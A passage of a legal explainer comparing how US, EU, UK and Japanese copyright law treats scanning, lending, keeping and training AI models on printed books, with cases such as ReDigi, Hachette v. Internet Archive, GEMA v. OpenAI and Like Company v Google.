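The main document covering public domain books that Google scanned is Google's *Distribution Agreement for Non-Profit Uses*, a standard form that institutions sign before they receive the files. Institutions may use the scans only for "research, scholarly, or academic purposes". They may not sell or share the scans, charge others to use them, or build a commercial search service on them.

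The form does not mention AI, so its general terms decide what is allowed. A university laboratory could train a model on the scans to study how language changed in the nineteenth century, but it could not give the scans to a company funding the research. It is less clear whether the laboratory could publish the trained model. Copyright would not prevent this, since the books are in the public domain, but if the model had memorized some of them, Google could argue that publishing it shared the scans and so broke the contract.

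For copyrighted books, HathiTrust supports what it calls "non-consumptive" research, in which software analyses the text but the researcher does not read or display substantial parts of it. Counting how often novelists used a word clearly qualifies, but training a language model is a doubtful case. Although nobody reads the books during training, a model that has memorized them can reproduce long passages. A commercial developer is therefore unlikely to get copyrighted scans from HathiTrust, even if a court would find the training itself fair.

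### Why an owner cannot resell a scan

The first-sale rule does not let an owner pass on a scan as freely as a paper book, because sending a file creates another copy. The leading case is *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2018 in an opinion by Judge Leval, who also wrote the Google Books opinion.

ReDigi let people resell songs they had bought from Apple's iTunes store. Its software checked that the seller had bought the song lawfully. It then moved the file to ReDigi's server in small blocks, deleting each block from the seller's computer as it was copied, so the whole song never existed in both places at once. ReDigi argued that it had therefore moved the seller's copy rather than made a new one.

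Leval disagreed because putting the song on the server created a new copy, and deleting the old one did not change that. The first-sale rule protects the "particular" copy that the owner bought, and the buyer on ReDigi received a different one. Leval also rejected fair use, because ReDigi had added nothing to the songs and sold files that, unlike used paperbacks, were as good as new to the record companies' own customers at lower prices.

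As the trial judge in the case pointed out, an owner may still sell the device that holds a lawful file, because the sale requires no copying. A developer could try this with scans by handing over the hard drives. But Anthropic's scans are lawful only because Alsup found them to be fair use, partly because Anthropic had not distributed them. A court would probably treat the sale of a drive full of novels as a new use, and the format-change argument would not justify it.

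### Why a library may not lend its scans freely

Lending scans looks easier to defend than selling them, since the library gets the book back. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, relied on this argument in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* but lost in the Second Circuit in 2024. Four large publishers had sued it in 2020 over 127 titles that it lent online under controlled digital lending, in which a library lends no more scans at a time than it has paper copies.

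The Archive argued that it was doing what libraries have always done. It owned the books, and nobody could borrow the paper copy while a reader had the file. It said that technology only made the loan more efficient and that the Archive made no profit. Its experts also found no evidence that the lending reduced publishers' sales.

The court agreed that the use was non-commercial, which the trial judge had denied, but rejected the rest. It reasoned that lending a book more efficiently still supplies the same text for the same purpose. Copyright reserves to the author the right to turn printed books into e-books, and keeping the number of loans equal to the number of paper books did not change that. The sales evidence did not persuade the judges either. Libraries pay publishers for licences to lend e-books, and would have little reason to do so if they could lend their own scans.

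The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it has removed more than 500,000 books from its lending library.

A developer therefore cannot make up for destroying paper books by giving a library the scans to lend. It has a stronger legal case if it gives scans to libraries that already own the same books, for search or for readers with disabilities. The Second Circuit accepted a similar exchange between Google and its partner libraries. No court has considered such an exchange by a developer that bought its own copies, and the developer could no longer argue that it had kept its scans to itself.

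### Harvard's release of public domain scans

Books in the public domain raise none of these copyright problems, and under American law an exact scan of an old page does not get a new copyright. *Institutional Books 1.0*, which Harvard published in June 2025, is probably the largest release for AI so far from a single library's collection.

Google scanned Harvard's books while the university was a partner in the Library Project. The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard's law library, downloaded the university's copies of the scans from Google and prepared them for training, with money from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the group's technical report, the full set had 1,075,899 volumes. The group released the 983,004 it identified as public domain and held back the other 92,895, or about 9 percent.

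The released books contain 242 billion tokens, about 246,000 a book. Harvard published catalogue data along with two versions of the recognized text, the original output of Google's software and a version the group had cleaned up.

Scans of public-domain books can still come with conditions. Harvard made the first users accept early-access terms that restricted commercial use and redistribution. A company that wants to build a product on the books therefore needs Harvard's agreement or has to find and scan other copies.

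## The rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have no open-ended fair use defence. Each has a specific exception that lets people copy works for computer analysis, known as text and data mining. Under the European and British exceptions, a developer must show that it had lawful access to the book, meaning a legal right to access the text. The law also limits how long the developer may keep the scan or what it may do with it. Japan's exception depends mainly on the purpose of the copying. Destroying a book after scanning does not help a developer's defence in any of the three, because none of the exceptions depends on what happens to the paper.

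### The two European exceptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to allow two kinds of text and data mining.

Article 3 lets research organisations (such as universities) and cultural heritage institutions (such as public libraries and museums) copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. They must store the copies securely and may keep them for research, including to check earlier results, with no set time limit. Contract terms that forbid the copying are unenforceable.

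Article 4 applies to anyone, including companies. It allows the copying of "lawfully accessible" works for mining, but with two limits that Article 3 lacks. The developer may keep the copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining", and the exception does not apply if the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right, usually called opting out. The rule against contract terms also does not cover Article 4.

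Anthropic's permanent library would fit Article 4 badly, since mining hardly seems to require keeping books that the company never meant to train on again. A developer that trains a new model every year has a better argument for keeping its copies, because the directive does not specify whether "the purposes" means a single project or a continuing programme.

A company could try to use Article 3 through a university. The directive encourages partnerships and lets researchers use a private partner's technology. But an institution does not count as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

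German courts have read the research exception broadly. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for AI training, for copying a photograph while it built one. In December 2025 Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed the claim, relying on both the research exception (HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*) and the general exception (CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). The photographer appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 (CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026)). LAION's dataset held links to pictures, not the pictures themselves, so the case does not show that a non-profit could scan library books and give the files to companies.

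### Printed books and the opt-out

The directive's authors were thinking mostly of digital content, and printed books raise two difficulties.

The directive defines mining as the analysis of text and data "in digital form". A developer with a paper book has to create the digital form first, and the directive does not mention scanning. A Munich court held in 2026 that the exception covers the copies that analysis requires, such as format conversions, and a scan is arguably one of these. National wording may be narrower. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, quotes a 2025 Italian provision on AI training that refers to works "contained on networks or in databases". Read literally, that wording excludes a book on a library shelf, though Italy's general mining rules might still cover it.

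The other difficulty is how a publisher opts out. For material on the open web, the publisher has to reserve its rights in a machine-readable form. For everything else, under the directive's preamble, the publisher can use a contract or "a unilateral declaration", so a statement on the copyright page should be enough. Penguin Random House began printing one in 2024. An ordinary "all rights reserved" line is probably too general, because the publisher has to reserve its rights expressly.

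A second-hand novel from 1995 has no such notice, but its publisher could announce today that it reserves the rights to its whole backlist. The directive does not specify how hard a developer has to look for such an announcement. The developer also has to check before scanning, because copying a reserved book infringes copyright unless another exception applies.

### Whether a library loan gives lawful access

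The directive does not define lawful access. Its preamble lists open access policies, contracts such as subscriptions, material that is freely available online, and "other lawful means". The legal scholars Tatiana-Eleni Synodinou and Giorgos Vrakas call "other lawful means" a broad catch-all in *Lawful Access as a Gatekeeper for TDM in the EU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They connect the lawful access condition to earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *ACI Adam*, the court held that people may not make private copies from an unlawful source, even if they do not know it is unlawful. It later applied similar reasoning to digital copies that libraries lend.

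A genuine library book is a lawful source, and a person who borrows a novel in the ordinary way has lawful access to it. A commercial developer that borrows books in bulk, however, faces three objections.

The first concerns the loan itself. Unlike American law, EU law gives authors a separate right over lending. Member states may exempt public libraries from it, generally on condition that authors receive some payment. A loan counts as lending only if it brings the library no economic or commercial advantage. If the library gets a free scan of each book in return, as Michigan did, a publisher could argue that the library is really renting out its books, which the exemption does not cover. The library could answer that it receives no money and only recovers its costs. If the publisher is right, the loan is unlawful, and the developer's access probably is too.

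The loan agreement may also forbid scanning. Because Article 4 does not override contract terms, a developer that scanned the books anyway would at least be in breach of contract, and a court might find that it never had lawful access for this purpose.

Finally, permission to read a work may not include permission to copy it. In *GEMA v Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court found that the music generator Suno lacked lawful access to songs it had copied from YouTube, according to Conventus Law. Anyone could listen to the songs there, but Suno had bypassed a technical barrier against downloading them. This objection is the weakest for books, because the ruling depended on that barrier and printed books don't have one.

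So a library loan probably can give a company lawful access, provided that the library may lawfully lend on those terms and agrees to the scanning. The Court of Justice has not settled the question. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?*, argues that the lawful-access requirement can complicate the Article 3 exception or make it inoperable, even for the universities the exception was meant to help.

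Buying the book removes most of these doubts. In Europe, a purchased copy has an advantage because the buyer clearly has the right to read the book, not because a file replaces the paper.

### Libraries' own scans and Google's

European courts have been less willing than the Second Circuit to let anyone scan whole collections. In *TU Darmstadt v Ulmer* (2014), a German university library had turned down a publisher's offer to sell it an e-book of a history textbook, then scanned the book and put it on reading terminals in the building. The Court of Justice held that only an agreed licence, not an offer, would have prevented the library from relying on the EU rule that lets libraries show works on such terminals. It reasoned that this right would mean little unless libraries could also digitise the books.

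The same reasoning helps a developer that scans printed books for text mining, because a right to mine them means little if nobody may scan them. But the court limited the library's right to specific acts of copying, which would not normally cover digitising an entire collection. The terminal rule also did not allow readers to print the book or save it to a USB stick. A member state could permit that only under other exceptions, with fair compensation for the author.

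The 2019 directive gave libraries a clearer right to make preservation copies. Article 6 lets them copy any work permanently in their collections, in any format, as far as preservation requires. The Second Circuit left the question of preservation copying open in *HathiTrust*. A company may do the scanning on a library's behalf, but it must rely on Article 4 for any scan it keeps for itself, because that scan is not a preservation copy.

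Google lost the main French case over its library scanning. On 18 December 2009 a Paris court ruled for the publishing group La Martinière, which included Éditions du Seuil, and for associations of French publishers and authors. Google argued that American law should govern because it had scanned the books in the United States. The court applied French law, which has no fair use exception. It held that scanning entire books infringed copyright and that the excerpts did not qualify as short quotations. It awarded the publishers €300,000 and set a penalty of €10,000 for each day Google failed to comply with its ruling. Google appealed and later settled with the plaintiffs.

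The ruling predates the mining exceptions by a decade. Google could now argue that Article 4 covers its index for books whose rights holders have not opted out. It would still have trouble defending the excerpts, because the exceptions allow copying and extraction but not showing the text to the public.

### Copies that stay in the model

A developer that deletes its scans on time may still have copies of books in its model. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued OpenAI over song lyrics in the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The court held that the memorised lyrics were a reproduction, and that the mining exception covered building a training collection but not the copies inside the model. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure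 in Germany, and lists an appeal as pending.

The same judges went further in the Suno case. Suno argued that its model could not hold even 1 percent of its training data. The judges answered that GEMA was claiming only six compositions, and that an inexact copy was enough, as with a compressed MP3 file. According to the translation in PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, they added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. That reading would make Article 4 almost useless for large models, because any developer would have to prove that its model had not memorised any of the books it was trained on. The judgment is not final.

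Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the Court of Justice), takes a more favourable view of training. On 3 November 2026 he gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the court. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Szpunar thinks the mining exception generally allows training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He would exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and require developers to respect opt-outs, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German trade article.

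The opinion does not bind the judges, and they may never reach this part of it. Szpunar advised them to reject the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. Like Company also relies on a special right of press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar himself calls some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). If the court follows his advice, the Munich rulings may remain the most detailed European decisions on memorised copies for some time.

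### The United Kingdom

Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, is narrower than either European exception. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contract terms cannot take this right away. The copy becomes infringing if the person transfers it to anyone else, or uses it for another purpose, without the copyright owner's permission.

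A commercial AI developer therefore cannot rely on section 29A, whether it bought the books or borrowed them. A university may scan its own books to study them, but may not then give the scans to a company. Google's arrangement with Michigan, in which both received a scan, would break the rule on transfers even if Google had been a charity.

The government has twice proposed a wider exception. In 2022 it planned to allow mining for any purpose, but dropped the plan after creative industries objected. In December 2024 it consulted on a version closer to Article 4, with an opt-out. After further protests, it told Parliament in March 2026, in a report required by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, that it no longer had a preferred option, and it left section 29A unchanged.

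British law applies to copying in Britain, which limits its effect on companies that train elsewhere. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its argument that the finished image model was an infringing copy, since the model did not store the pictures. A week later the Munich judges reached the opposite conclusion about language models, partly because GEMA could show that the models reproduced the lyrics.

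### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in effect since 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not for a person to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Data analysis is one of the listed examples. The article therefore covers scanning a novel to calculate statistics from it, but not scanning it for employees to read.

The article does not require lawful access or a non-commercial purpose, and publishers cannot opt out. It sets no time limit on keeping copies, but if the developer later lets people read the scans for their content, the law treats that as a new act of reproduction. The main limit is a proviso excluding uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

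In March 2024, a panel of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance on AI, which does not bind courts. One of its examples of unreasonable harm is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The guidance also says that the exception may not apply if a developer trains a model partly to reproduce the expression in the works. It tells developers not to collect data from sites they know carry pirated copies. It does not say that using pirated copies always rules out the exception, but it warns that a developer who knowingly collects data from such sites is more likely to be liable if its system later produces infringing output.

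Japanese companies used to cut the spines off customers' books, scan the pages and return digital files for the customers to read. In 2014 the Intellectual Property High Court held that one such company infringed copyright, because the company made the copies itself and could not rely on its customers' right to copy for private use. Article 30-4 would not protect that business today, because the copies were made for reading, but it probably would protect a company that scanned the same books only to train a model.

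### Borrowing 1,000 books

Suppose a company borrows 1,000 copyrighted books from a public library, which agrees in writing to the scanning. Working in one country, the company scans the books, returns them, trains a general chatbot on the scans, and lets nobody read the files.

| | May it scan the books? | May it keep the scans? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably, except for books whose owners have opted out | Only while it needs them for mining | Not very sure |
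| United Kingdom | No, without licences | No | Very sure |
| Japan | Probably | Yes, for analysis but not for reading | Fairly sure |

In the EU, if publishers have opted out for 300 of the 1,000 books, the company may scan at most 700. Those scans are lawful only if the loan counts as lawful access and Article 4 of the copyright directive covers scans of paper books. The company should be able to keep the scans after returning the books, because the directive allows copies to be kept for as long as text and data mining requires and does not mention continued access. If the chatbot memorises one of the novels, the model would be an infringing copy under the Munich rulings, even if the scan was lawful.

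In Japan the loan matters much less, because Article 30-4 sets no condition on how the company got access to the book. A court might still find unreasonable harm, for instance if the publisher already sold the same books as a dataset for AI training.

The answer in the United Kingdom would be different if a university did the work for non-commercial research, but the university could not then pass the scans to the company. The company could instead ship the books to the United States for scanning. Using borrowed books for training is untested there but defensible under fair use.
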